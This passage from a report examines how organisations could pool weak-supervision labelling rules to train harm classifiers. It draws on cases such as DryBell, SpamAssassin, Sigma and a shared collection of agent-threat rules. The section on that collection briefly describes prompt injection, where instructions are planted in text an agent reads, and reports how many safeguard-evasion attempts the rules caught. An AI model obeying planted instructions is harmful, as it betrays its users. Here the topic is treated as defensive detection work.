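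A chat service could use this to catch scammers earlier. Suppose it takes a month of complaints to show that an account belongs to a scammer. A rule based on complaints would come too late to protect the first victims, but it could label last year's conversations. A classifier trained on those labelled conversations might then recognise a scam from its opening messages, provided they contained some sign of it.

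To measure how much the slow signals mattered, Bach and colleagues removed every rule that depended on them, leaving only pattern-based rules. They report scores relative to a baseline classifier trained directly on the hand-labelled development set. In the topic task, the classifier's F1 was 14% below this baseline without the slow signals and 17.5% above it with them. In the product task, F1 was 37.5% below the baseline without the slow signals and 5.2% above it with them.

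Most of the improvement came from precision, which roughly doubled in the topic task and rose even more in the product task, while recall fell in both. Pattern rules alone had found plenty of the right content but also too much of the wrong content. The test doesn't show that speed or privacy caused the improvement, since the slow rules may simply have been better.

### What DryBell achieved

The third task was to classify events on two Google platforms as they happened. All three tasks are summarised here.

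| Task | Unlabelled examples | Rules | Positive examples in test set | Gold labels for development | Hand labels needed to match the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 684,000 | 10 | 0.86% | 11,000 | about 80,000 |
| Product | 6.5 million | 8 | 1.48% | 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| Live events | not published | 140 | not published | not published | not published |

Two of the results include comparisons with hand labels, and the topic result is the stronger. A developer quickly wrote ten rules, and the resulting classifier matched one trained on about 80,000 hand labels. A classifier trained on 175,000 hand labels scored only 4.6 F1 points higher.

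It is doubtful that DryBell reduced the need for hand labels in the product task. The developer had 14,000 hand labels to consult, more than the 12,000 needed to train a classifier that matched the finished one. Yet the baseline trained on those 14,000 labels did slightly worse than DryBell, so the two hand-labelled sets presumably differed in some way that Bach and colleagues don't explain.

The product task shows why a team might prefer rules even without a large saving. Google widened the product category to include accessories and parts, so examples labelled "not in the category" might now belong in it. The team had to relabel all of those examples or throw them away, and even the old positive labels slightly lowered the new classifier's F1. The team replaced the old labels with eight new rules.

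Using the label model's estimated weights instead of equal weights raised F1 by 7.7% in the topic task but by only 1.9% in the product task.

For live events, the baseline was a logical OR, which labels an event positive if any source does. This works poorly with 140 sources because their false alarms add up. If each source independently mislabelled 0.1% of ordinary events as positive, an OR would mislabel 13% of them. The classifier trained on DryBell's labels found 58% more events of interest than the one trained on the OR's labels, and scored 4.5% higher on an internal measure of quality. Its scores were also spread out, while the other classifier's were almost all near the extremes.

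DryBell found more events even though an OR produces more positive labels. This may be because both classifiers could flag only a limited number of events and DryBell's ranked them better, but Google did not publish the details.

The estimated accuracies revealed poor sources among the 140. Fixing these sources was presumably easier inside one company, where an engineer can find out who maintains a source and ask for a correction.

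There are several reasons for caution about applying these results to harm detection:

- Google did not identify any of the three tasks as harm detection.
- It published only relative scores for the content tasks. An F1 that is 17.5% higher could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.235 or from 0.80 to 0.94.
- The test sets were small for such rare categories. About 95 positive examples determined the topic result and about 190 the product result.

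### Spam rules that volunteers test on their own mail

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, shows how people who don't share an employer can test one another's rules. It consists of many small rules, each with a score. It adds up the scores of the rules that match an email and, by default, treats the email as spam if the total reaches 5.0. This resembles the weighted vote in a label model, but SpamAssassin's developers set the scores using emails whose true labels they know.

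Volunteers provide those labels while keeping their email private. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs*, each volunteer applies by email and describes their background so that the project can vet them. Every night, a script on the volunteer's computer downloads the latest rules and runs them on their own mail, which they have already sorted into spam and wanted mail. The script uploads only a log, with one line per email listing the rules that matched.

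Each log is in effect a label matrix with the correct labels included. AI companies could use the same arrangement to test shared rules on private conversations and exchange only the rules' votes. But the final classifier in data programming also needs text to train on, so the companies would have to share some text or each train their own classifier.

SpamAssassin needs these volunteers because few rule authors have enough mail for a proper test. A contributor quoted in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* says almost anyone can write a rule and see how they think it works, but only a few can check how it really works, and even then only for themselves.

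#### How a rule gets accepted

A new rule starts in its author's own area, called a sandbox, and the nightly tests include it automatically. An early plan, since marked as out of date, gives an idea of what the project looked for. Under the criteria in that plan, Apache SpamAssassin would accept a rule for spam if it:

- matched more than 0.25% of spam
- matched less than 1% of wanted mail
- had a ratio of at least 0.95 between its match rate on spam and the sum of its match rates on spam and wanted mail

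The ratio is the precision that the rule would have if half of all mail were spam. For example, a rule that matches 8.77% of spam and 0.21% of wanted mail has a ratio of 0.977. Judging rules by this ratio works well enough for email, where spam is common, but it would be far too lenient for rare harms. If 0.05% of messages were harmful, more than 99% of the messages that a rule with a ratio of 0.95 flagged would be harmless.

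Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* says that accepted rules are expected to become less effective over time, and that the project drops them from the published set when they no longer meet the criteria. A publishing script requires a rule to qualify on three separate days, so that the project doesn't react to one unusual night. New rules are exempt so that the project can respond quickly to an outbreak of spam.

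The same Apache SpamAssassin script contains a safeguard that probably never worked. It is meant to stop the script if fewer than three volunteers have sent results, since a rule could otherwise qualify based on one person's mail. But it counts volunteers by counting the spaces in a line of text that always contains enough spaces to pass. Nobody would notice the mistake while plenty of volunteers were taking part. A pool that relies on automatic checks should test them with data that ought to fail.

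#### How the scores are set

For version 3.3.0, the developers set the scores with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined candidate sets of scores and kept those that correctly classified the most emails from a hand-sorted collection of about a million. They then published the resulting scores for comments and a vote.

All those emails came from about seven people. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* reports about 15 people for version 3.1.0. Someone occasionally checked the logs for obvious mistakes, but the project calls the process "largely a trust system". A million emails can make the test look broader than it is. If none of the seven volunteers received newsletters in Turkish, for instance, the scores could be badly wrong for people who do.

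A rule's score also depends on which other rules are in the pool. SpamAssassin includes a statistical filter that estimates how likely an email is to be spam, with separate rules for different levels of probability. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that the rule for a very high probability can get a lower score than the rule for a somewhat high one. Emails that are almost certainly spam tend to match many other rules, so they need fewer points from this one. An organisation that copied the score into a different set of rules would score the rule too low.

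#### How false alarms come to light

The nightly logs record every match on wanted mail, so the project can measure each rule's false alarms. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin Rules Project* lists reports that break down the results by volunteer and show which rules overlap. A breakdown by contributor would be useful in any pool, because a rule that works well on average might fail completely on one organisation's data.

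Past results can't reveal every problem, though. One SpamAssassin rule looked for emails with dates far in the future, and its pattern included the year 2010. On January 1, 2010, the rule began to match nearly all new mail. O'Shea (2010), in *NOTICE*, warned that the rule could add up to 3.6 points to every message, leaving wanted mail only 1.4 points below the default spam threshold.

The project released a correction the same day, but someone had already supplied one five months earlier, according to Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010). The earlier correction had not reached the standard Debian package, which many servers install. It only changed the pattern to start at 2020, which would have postponed the problem by ten years.

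### Security rules that each organisation tunes for itself

Sigma is a common format for rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. YARA does the same job for files. The main Sigma collection has more than 3,000 rules from hundreds of contributors. Anyone can propose a rule through the code-sharing site GitHub. SigmaHQ, the group that runs the collection, relies on peer review by professional rule writers.

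Sigma rules have no weights, but each has a level, from informational to critical, and a status such as "experimental" or "stable". The level describes how serious a match would be if it were real, so a critical rule may still be wrong most of the time. A data programming pipeline could not use the level as a measure of accuracy and would have to estimate each rule's accuracy itself.

Users convert the rules into their own monitoring system's query language and adjust them there, because a firewall change might be alarming at one company and routine at another. Panther's *Sigma Rules* shows a rule for detecting such changes, with notes that an administrator may have made the change and a suggestion to add exceptions for expected behaviour. Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0* explains that version 2.0 of the format added filters for this purpose.

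Users who find a false alarm can report it on GitHub, but most will probably just add an exception to their own copy, so nobody else learns about the problem. A Sigma rule with no reported false alarms may be accurate, or few of its users may report them. SpamAssassin's tests only count false alarms and Sigma's notes only list reasons for them, but a pool of labelling rules would benefit from both.

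### Shared rules for online safety and AI misuse

Online safety teams also share software. ROOST, a non-profit, distributes open-source safety tools, including Osprey, an engine that platforms can use to run their own moderation rules. Two platforms with the same engine could exchange rules more easily, but they would still need to agree on who reviews the rules and where to report false alarms.

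A common format would help in itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of open safety tools often duplicate one another's work and that the tools often don't work together. It also reports that people who moderate online platforms and those who work on responsible AI use different terms and risk categories, which makes it harder to share what they know.

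Nobody appears to have published a case in which several organisations pooled labelling rules for AI misuse and trained a classifier on the merged votes. This conclusion is tentative because companies could be doing it privately, and many keep their detection rules secret.

The closest public project is probably Agent Threat Rules, a collection of more than 400 patterns for detecting attacks on AI agents. Many target prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports that four organisations, including Microsoft and Cisco, have adopted the rules or merged them into their tools.

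However, most of the rules seem to come from one person. The maintainer, Adam Lin, told potential funders in Manifund's *Agent Threat Rules* that the collection, which then had 344 rules, was "built solo" in about 55 days. Lin also has the final say on which rules are included. The project planned to hand control to a nine-seat committee but had not formed one by late May 2026. The adopters use the rules directly, without a label model. For example, the plugin for ADK, a toolkit for building agents, can block a message as soon as a rule matches it.

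Agent Threat Rules is easy to contribute to. A person can describe an attack in an online form with a single example, and a bot turns it into a draft rule for someone to finish. Every rule must come with at least one text that it should match and one that it shouldn't, and a rule needs five of each to count as stable. When the project confirms a false alarm that users reported, it adds the text to the rule's tests, so a later edit can't bring back the same mistake unnoticed.

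These tests check that a rule does what its author intended, but they don't measure how much the whole collection misses. Lin told Help Net Security that every rule had passed its own tests. The rules caught 98% of one set of 650 real attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but only 38.5% of a wider set from the same testing tool. They caught between 1.3% and 5% on three sets of plainly worded harmful requests, and none on two sets of reworded attacks.

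Socket's *agent-threat-rules* lists a precision of 100% for many of the test sets, but those sets contain only attacks, so the rules had nothing harmless to flag by mistake. A scan of 96,096 published add-ons for AI agents is more informative. The rules flagged about 1.35% of them, and the project confirmed that at least 57.7% of the flagged add-ons were malicious. The true figure may be higher because nobody had labelled the full set.

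Shared rules can spread quickly. On May 11, 2026, a Microsoft coding agent submitted tests for two recently disclosed flaws in Microsoft software, and Agent Threat Rules published two new rules just over two hours later. The new rules matched two of the four test cases. Microsoft's toolkit automatically updates its copy of the rules every week. This is useful during an attack, but it could also spread a mistaken or malicious rule.

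### What to record about each rule

People outside the team that wrote a rule need more than its code to use it safely. The Sigma format is a useful model because it has fields for much of this information, but nearly all of them are optional. SigmaHQ's *Sigma Rules*, the documentation for a software library that reads the format, requires only a title, a log source and a pattern to detect. SigmaHQ's *Rule Creation Guide* requires more from contributors to the main collection, including an author, a description and references.

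The table shows what a fuller record might look like for Redwood's weapon rule, which votes "harmful" on text that contains "sliced" and a weapon word but no food word. The policy version and dates are invented.

| Item | Entry for the weapon rule | Closest Sigma field |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and policy version | Injury to a person or animal, including illness and death; version 1 | description, tags |
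| Author | Redwood Research | author |
| Data it was built on | An archive of fan fiction | logsource, references |
| When it abstains | Whenever any of the three conditions fails | none |
| Known false alarms | "His sword sliced the air" | falsepositives |
| Dependencies | Lists of weapon words and food words | related |
| Date | Written in March 2022, last changed in May 2022 | date, modified |

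**Definition and policy version.** Without a definition for each label, a difference in meaning between teams looks like a mistake. The version matters when a policy changes, as it did in Google's product task. If the rules aren't marked with the policy version they follow, the people running the pool must recheck all of them or let outdated ones keep voting. Sigma's tags can link a rule to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, so that authors share a vocabulary. Harmful content has many competing lists of categories, so a rule's record would have to include both the list and the category.

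**Author.** The author field records whom to ask when a rule behaves strangely. If the rule turns out to be careless or malicious, the field also helps to find others from the same source. According to Kaspersky's description of the field, Sigma accepts a nickname or social media handle, so the entry doesn't prove who wrote the rule. A pool that gives contributors different levels of trust would need to verify who they are.

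An author usually adjusts a rule until it works on a particular set of examples. If another team unknowingly tests the rule on the same examples, the rule will look more accurate than it is. The Sigma rule format has a logsource field for the kind of log a rule is meant for, which prevents some obvious misuse, but it has no field for the examples the author used.

Sigma and SpamAssassin rules either match or don't, and a failure to match could mean either a "safe" vote or an abstention. Suppose ten teams each contribute a keyword rule for a different kind of threat. A message that matches only one of them should get one "harmful" vote and nine abstentions. If the pipeline records the failures to match as "safe" votes, a majority vote will label the message safe by nine to one. The pool could then miss nearly every threat, even though each rule works as its author intended.

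If a rule's record doesn't list its **known false alarms**, every new user has to discover them again. The list also helps teams decide where to use the rule. For example, a rule that wrongly flags swords slicing the air would cause trouble on a platform for fantasy stories but might not matter on a news site. Actual examples are better than general warnings because a program can run the rule on them after every change.

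**Dependencies.** Sigma's related field links a rule to other rules, but labelling rules also depend on things such as word lists and models. If a model's maintainers retrain it, every rule that uses the model may start to vote differently, even though the rule's own code hasn't changed. Without a list of dependencies, the teams that wrote those rules may not know why. The list can also show that several apparently separate rules use the same model and so may share its errors.

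**Date.** Dating each rule makes it possible to find old ones and check which predate a policy change or a new kind of scam. Sigma records the creation date and the date of the last significant change separately, so a recent edit doesn't hide a rule's age. Neither date would have prevented SpamAssassin's problem in 2010, when a rule failed because the calendar reached a year in its pattern. A review scheduled before then might have prevented it.

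## When teams define harm differently

A written record of each team's definition of harm can show people that two teams disagree, but the label model doesn't use that record. According to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), label models estimate one unobserved true label for each example, so they still treat a difference in policy as an error.

### How one policy becomes the truth

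Suppose eight teams each contribute a rule for detecting abuse, and each rule applies its team's policy perfectly. Five teams prohibit both threats and insults. The other three allow insults on their forums and prohibit only threats. Of 1,000 messages, 20 contain threats and another 60 contain only insults.

| Type of message | Number | Five broader rules | Three narrower rules | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
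| Threat | 20 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Insult only | 60 | harmful | safe | harmful |
| Neither | 920 | safe | safe | safe |

The label model must infer which votes on the insults are errors. If the broader policy is taken as correct, three rules make 60 errors each, or 180 in total, compared with 300 from five rules if the narrower policy is taken as correct. A model that gives each rule a single accuracy favours the explanation with fewer errors, so it labels the insults harmful.

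It then rates the narrower rules 94% accurate, because they match the merged labels on 940 messages, but a rule that always voted "safe" would score 92%. Their recall against the merged labels is only 25%, since they flag 20 of the 80 "harmful" messages. Yet the narrower rules made no mistakes by their own teams' standards. An engineer looking for poor sources, as Google's engineers did with DryBell, might well remove them.

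A final classifier that reproduced the merged labels exactly would flag all 80 messages. Its precision would be 25% on the three forums that allow insults.

Nobody has decided which policy the pool should follow, so the outcome depends on how many rules each side contributes and on the type of label model. If the narrower teams submitted six rules between them instead of three, the same model would switch to the narrower policy. A model with separate error rates for harmful and safe messages would favour the broader policy even if only three rules followed it and five followed the narrower one. This is because three independent rules are much less likely to raise false alarms on the same 60 of 980 safe messages than five are to miss the same 60 of 80 harmful messages.

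### How much labels differ in practice

*Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2022) studies Pleroma, a social network of independently run servers. Each server's administrator decides what to allow, but posts spread from one server to another.

The researchers compared two labels on 9.9 million posts. One was the content warning that authors can attach to their own posts, and 5.4% of the posts had one. The other came from Perspective, a Google tool that estimates what share of people would call a text toxic. It gave 12.15% of the posts a score above 0.5, which the researchers counted as toxic.

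To compare the labels, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most posts get the same label. At the rates above, two unrelated sets of labels would agree on about 84% of posts. The kappa between content warnings and Perspective was 0.01, so the two agreed barely more often than that.

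The two labels can disagree even when both are applied carefully. For example, some users attached warnings to posts about war news, which can be upsetting without being rude. But a label model that used both labels as labelling rules would treat them as two poor detectors of the same thing.

Bin Zia and colleagues also tested how inconsistent labels affect a classifier. They trained one for each server on Perspective's labels, with an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the toxic and non-toxic classes) of 0.84. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels lowered macro-F1 by 11.9%. To imitate a difference in policy, they then relabelled all posts about each server's most popular topic, apart from general conversation, as non-toxic. That lowered macro-F1 by only 4.7%.

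The paper attributes the smaller drop to consistency, since each server's labels still followed one policy. The relabelling probably also changed fewer labels, because it affected only toxic posts on one topic. The result supports letting each community train a classifier on its own policy. It is weaker evidence about pooling, because no classifier in this test was trained on several conflicting policies at once.

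Published datasets can be even harder to reconcile, because they often use different categories. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) uses one dataset that labels posts "sexist" or "racist" and another that records which group a post targets, such as women, Muslims or Asian people. The researchers could convert the second set of labels into the first by counting hatred of women and LGBT people as sexist and the rest as racist, but they couldn't do the reverse, because the label "racist" doesn't show which group a post attacks. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

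Jin and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of definitions from the effect of data. They used a method that starts with only the names of the categories, finds related words in a set of posts and labels the posts using those words, which act as definitions. The table shows how well three versions of the classifier identified the targets of posts in the second dataset.

| Source of training posts | Source of word lists | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
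|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | First dataset | 69.8% | 58.3 |
| First dataset | Second dataset | 75.1% | 57.8 |
| Second dataset | Second dataset | 81.4% | 76.6 |

Changing the definitions and changing the data affected accuracy about equally. Macro-F1, which gives small categories as much weight as large ones, improved only when the posts changed as well as the definitions. The first dataset contained the word "Asian" just four times, so the classifier couldn't learn much about hatred of Asian people from a better definition. Even if teams agree on definitions, their pooled data may lack examples of some harms.

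### Mapping rules to a shared taxonomy

Teams that disagree about what is "harmful" may still agree about narrower categories. In the example, the rules could assign the labels "threat" or "insult", and each team could then choose which of these its platform prohibits. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) similarly proposes that human annotators record the guideline behind each label, information that most projects lose.

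Rewriting the rules takes the most effort. If a rule outputs "harmful" for both threats and insults, its output doesn't distinguish them, so renaming that output isn't enough. The same problem affects commercial moderation services. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which compares several of them with a new multilingual moderation model, maps OpenAI's "harassment" category to "insults" but splits Microsoft's "hate" category between "insults" and "hate". Some services have no equivalent for some categories.

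Relabelling the examples is safer than translating their old labels, but more expensive. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine safety datasets into 15 categories of harm. Translating the old labels directly introduced mismatches and noise, so the researchers relabelled everything. Three AI models agreed on both the safety label and the categories for 20,133 examples, and annotators reviewed the disputed ones.

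Narrow categories also leave fewer examples of each harm. If 20 harmful messages fall into ten categories, each category has two on average, far too few to estimate a rule's accuracy. The list of categories will also need updating, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that guard models with a fixed set need retraining or relabelling when a platform adds a category.

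### A separate label model for each policy

If each rule's record states its policy, the pool can have a separate label model for each policy. In the example, both models would produce exactly the right labels for their teams. But each model would have fewer rules. The triplet method needs at least three rules, so it would stop working for the narrower policy if one of that policy's teams left.

Teams can recover some of this loss when one policy prohibits everything that the other does. The model for the broader policy can then use the narrower rules' "harmful" votes and treat their "safe" votes as abstentions. The model for the narrower policy can likewise use only the broader rules' "safe" votes. This requires one of the more flexible label models, since these rules would abstain more often on one class than on the other.

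When the records don't state a policy, patterns of agreement may reveal it. In the example, two rules with the same policy have a kappa of 1. Two with different policies agree on 94% of messages, but their kappa is only 0.38. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups human annotators by their patterns of agreement and trains a classifier to predict each group's labels separately.

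The best version of the annotator-grouping method had an average macro-F1 of 73.9 across 13 hate speech datasets, against 61.2 for classifiers trained on majority-vote labels. Little of that gain seems to come from grouping. Merging the annotators' judgements after training, rather than before, appears to have mattered more. Only six of the datasets had enough annotators to group. On those six, the same type of classifier averaged 72.1 with groups and 71.5 with every annotator kept separate, while majority vote averaged 64.3.

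### Predicting each contributor's judgement

A single classifier can learn many people's judgements without grouping them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Most of the classifier is shared, but it has a separate output for each annotator. If a platform needs one answer, it can take a majority vote of the outputs.

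Tested against majority-vote labels, this classifier had an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for one trained on those labels directly. Precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, which could be a bad trade for a detector of serious harm. Training took slightly longer than for the ordinary classifier (22.3 minutes compared with 20.5), but much less time than training 18 separate ones (158.4 minutes).

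Keeping each contributor's output separate also lets a platform send a message to human reviewers when the predicted judgements differ, or follow only the outputs of contributors who share its policy.

The approach works less well when some contributors have few positive examples. In a second test, on emotions in Reddit posts, some of the 82 annotators had never used certain labels in the training data. The approach did worse than the ordinary classifier on four of six emotions, although the ranges of scores largely overlapped. A team whose rule rarely labels anything "harmful" would cause the same problem.

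If a team contributes only one keyword rule, a classifier trained to predict that rule's votes learns the rule's mistakes along with the team's policy. Each team would need to supply several rules so that a label model could correct some of the mistakes before the classifier learns them.

### Writing much longer definitions

Some disagreements arise only because a definition is too short. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe a system at Cisco that replaces one-paragraph definitions with long documents they call constitutions. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Content counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. The document also includes exclusions, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases.

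Each constitution requires two separate labels. "Intent" means someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and "content" means harmful material appeared in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the AI refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. One platform might log that conversation while another ignores it.

A language model reads the whole document before it labels each conversation. The researchers look for gaps in the document by running models from different companies on the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

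In the main test, six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations, once with a paragraph and once with a constitution. For each category, the sample contained 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives, which the researchers weighted to match real traffic. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations two of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about intent.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Mini, paragraph | GPT-5.4 Mini, constitution | GPT-5.4 Nano, paragraph | GPT-5.4 Nano, constitution |
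|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 22.9 | 0.4 | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 7.2 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 |
| Hate speech | 2.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's disagreements about harassment fell 57-fold, the largest improvement, but its disagreements about non-violent crime fell less than threefold.

Part of the improvement may come from models flagging fewer conversations. Under the harassment constitution, models should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and this yielded as few as 16 positive examples. Models that flag few conversations can disagree on only a few. Berlin and Swanda report raw disagreement rather than kappa, which would have corrected for this.

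Labels can also be consistently wrong. When the researchers compared the first harassment constitution with human labels on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, it missed 65% of the requests that people considered harassment. Most of these were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, which it missed because it excluded political criticism. A series of corrections raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.65, but the constitution still missed 48% of the harassment requests.

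People seem to find such long documents hard to apply. Three human annotators using the constitution for non-violent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 HarmBench conversations, while three language models disagreed on 84. Three of four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, although the document lists piracy. For harassment, people disagreed on 43 of every 1,000 conversations, close to the models' 38.

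In a pool of rules, mainly the language-model labellers would benefit, since a keyword rule can't follow 300 lines of exclusions. Weaker language models struggle with them too. In 93% of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, Nano had flagged too much, typically by matching a harmful keyword and ignoring the exclusions. The teams would also have to agree on one document or maintain several.

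### Disagreements that definitions can't settle

Even with the constitutions, the three strongest models disagreed 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases by hand and found most of them truly ambiguous. Each model cited a different passage, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

Detailed guidelines can still remove a lot of disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.20 among people who followed their personal judgement, 0.15 among those given a short definition and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The experiment measured whether people could apply the guidelines, though they may still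 have thought the guidelines were wrong.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for disagreement: people may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. They found signs of each in 350 AI conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the AI's reply. Better instructions would fix that. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough. Clearer wording would help, but someone has to choose it, and that choice may depend on values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and a difference in values is blurry.

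One test is to show two teams the messages they disagree about, alongside the written definition. If a team then corrects its rule, it had probably misread the definition. If it keeps the rule because its users accept insults, it has a different policy, and rewording the definition won't change that.

More expertise doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to differences in their professional frameworks and norms.

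### Whether to produce a single label

A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, so it needs one answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that a company enforcing a content policy needs labels that consistently follow that policy. Once the policy is written down, outsiders can challenge it, and any disagreement among annotators indicates an error or a gap in the guidelines.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that a single label usually represents the largest group of annotators, though nobody chose that group. They think much of the disagreement over questions such as what counts as harassment is irreducible. Their system predicts how each annotator would judge a comment and lets the platform choose a "jury" whose predicted votes decide the outcome. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

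Majority labels can also contradict one another. Davani and colleagues give the example of two posts that contain the same phrase but end up with opposite labels because different annotators saw them. In a pool, the same could happen if each post's majority label came from a different set of teams' rules.

However, a jury also produces a single verdict, and choosing its members is a policy decision. A platform could pick a jury to get the result it wants. Using a jury at least makes the choice explicit, whereas in the example with eight teams it depended on the number of rules and the type of label model.

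The case for a single label is therefore much stronger within one policy than across several. Teams that share a policy can reasonably treat most disagreements between their rules as errors, as a label model is designed to do. Teams with different policies would do better to keep their votes separate and produce one label per policy, unless they explicitly agree on a common policy. Davani and colleagues' training times suggest that the extra computing would be manageable, but getting every team to state its policy precisely is likely to be harder.

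## Copied rules and shared errors

Even when teams share a policy, their rules may not be independent. If three companies' rules all search for slurs from the same list, they will miss the same coded insults and wrongly flag the same news reports. A label model that assumes the rules are independent treats this agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

Ratner and colleagues saw Snorkel users write related rules, such as variations on one search pattern, similar rules applied to the original words and to their base forms, and lookups in overlapping databases. Teams in different organisations can also write related rules without knowing it, because they download the same public keyword lists, call the same moderation model or copy one another's code. For example, if the four organisations that have adopted Agent Threat Rules each contributed a detector to a pool, the pool would get four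 votes based largely on one set of patterns. No one seems to have published measurements of how much organisations copy from one another.

### How a copy distorts the accuracy estimates

Suppose a pool contains a 90% accurate rule, a 70% accurate rule and an exact copy of the 70% rule. The triplet method starts from the average product of each pair's votes. This average is 0.32 when the 90% rule is paired with either the 70% rule or its copy. The 70% rule and its copy always agree, so their average product is 1, whereas it would be 0.16 for two independent 70% rules.

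The method then calculates a, which is twice a rule's accuracy minus one:

a for the 90% rule = √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32

a for each copy = √(0.32 × 1 / 0.32) = 1

It therefore rates the two copies as 100% accurate and the rule that is actually 90% accurate as only 66% accurate. The merged labels always match the copies, so they are right on 70% of examples, compared with 90% for the best rule alone.

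Editing the copy hardly helps. If the edited version matches the original on 90% of examples and is still 70% accurate, the method estimates that both versions are about 95% accurate and that the rule with 90% accuracy is 68% accurate.

A larger pool gives some protection because the method can take the median over many triplets, most of which may contain no copies. In a pool of ten rules, the median gives the right accuracies if three are copies of one another and the rest are independent. If four are copies, most of the triplets used to rate a copied rule contain another copy, and the rule's estimated accuracy jumps to 100%.

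Maximum likelihood has the same weakness. Ratner and colleagues give an example with five independent rules that are 99% accurate and five identical rules that are right half the time. If a model assumes that all ten rules are independent, it rates the identical ones 100% accurate and the good ones 50%. These estimates have the highest likelihood because the identical rules always agree, while the good ones occasionally disagree.

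### How copies outvote a better rule

Copied rules can distort the labels even if the label model has the correct accuracy for every rule. A rule that is 90% accurate has a weight of 2.20 and one that is 70% accurate has a weight of 0.85, so three copies of the 70% rule have a combined weight of 2.54 and outvote the better rule. The table shows what happens when the 90% rule votes "harmful" and every copy of the 70% rule votes "safe", assuming even prior odds.

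| Copies of the 70% rule | Combined weight | Calculated probability of harm | Correct probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 62% | 79% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 41% | 79% |
| 5 | 4.24 | 12% | 79% |

The 90% rule and the 70% rule disagree on 34% of examples, so this would happen often. Copies also make the model overconfident when the rules all agree. If the 90% rule and one 70% rule both vote "harmful", the probability of harm is 95%, but adding two more copies of the 70% rule raises the calculated figure to 99%.

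### Pooling the rules from Snorkel's user study

The closest published test of pooling comes from Snorkel's user study. Ratner and colleagues invited researchers from universities, companies and other organisations to a two-day workshop, where participants wrote rules to find married couples in news articles. They had about two and a half hours and typically wrote ten rules of about two lines each.

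Classifiers trained on a single participant's rules had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for classifiers trained on about 2,500 hand labels, or seven hours' worth. Scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7 across participants, so the result depended heavily on who wrote the rules.

Ratner and colleagues then pooled all 125 rules and had Snorkel learn which ones were correlated. The pool's merged labels had an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's. These scores are for the label model, not a trained classifier, so they aren't comparable with the 48.7. The pool's score rose as the model included more correlations, which suggests that accounting for redundant rules was part of the benefit.

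The result is encouraging because nobody had to pick out the good contributors in advance. But the participants had attended the same training and were working on the same task in good faith. Having more rules also did not make up for having worse ones, since the researchers' own 11 rules scored 57.4 on this task, slightly more than the 125 pooled rules.

### Learning which rules are related

Ratner and colleagues found that asking users to declare related rules was impractical. Users often didn't know which rules were related, and the relationships changed whenever someone edited a rule. Whether rules are related also depends on the data. Searches for "kill" and "shoot" may rarely match the same message on a cookery site but often do on a gaming forum.

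Snorkel can instead look for related rules in the votes. For each pair of rules, it estimates whether one rule's votes help predict the other's beyond what the unknown true label would explain. If the effect exceeds a chosen threshold, Snorkel adds a term for that pair to the label model, so the model no longer counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence.

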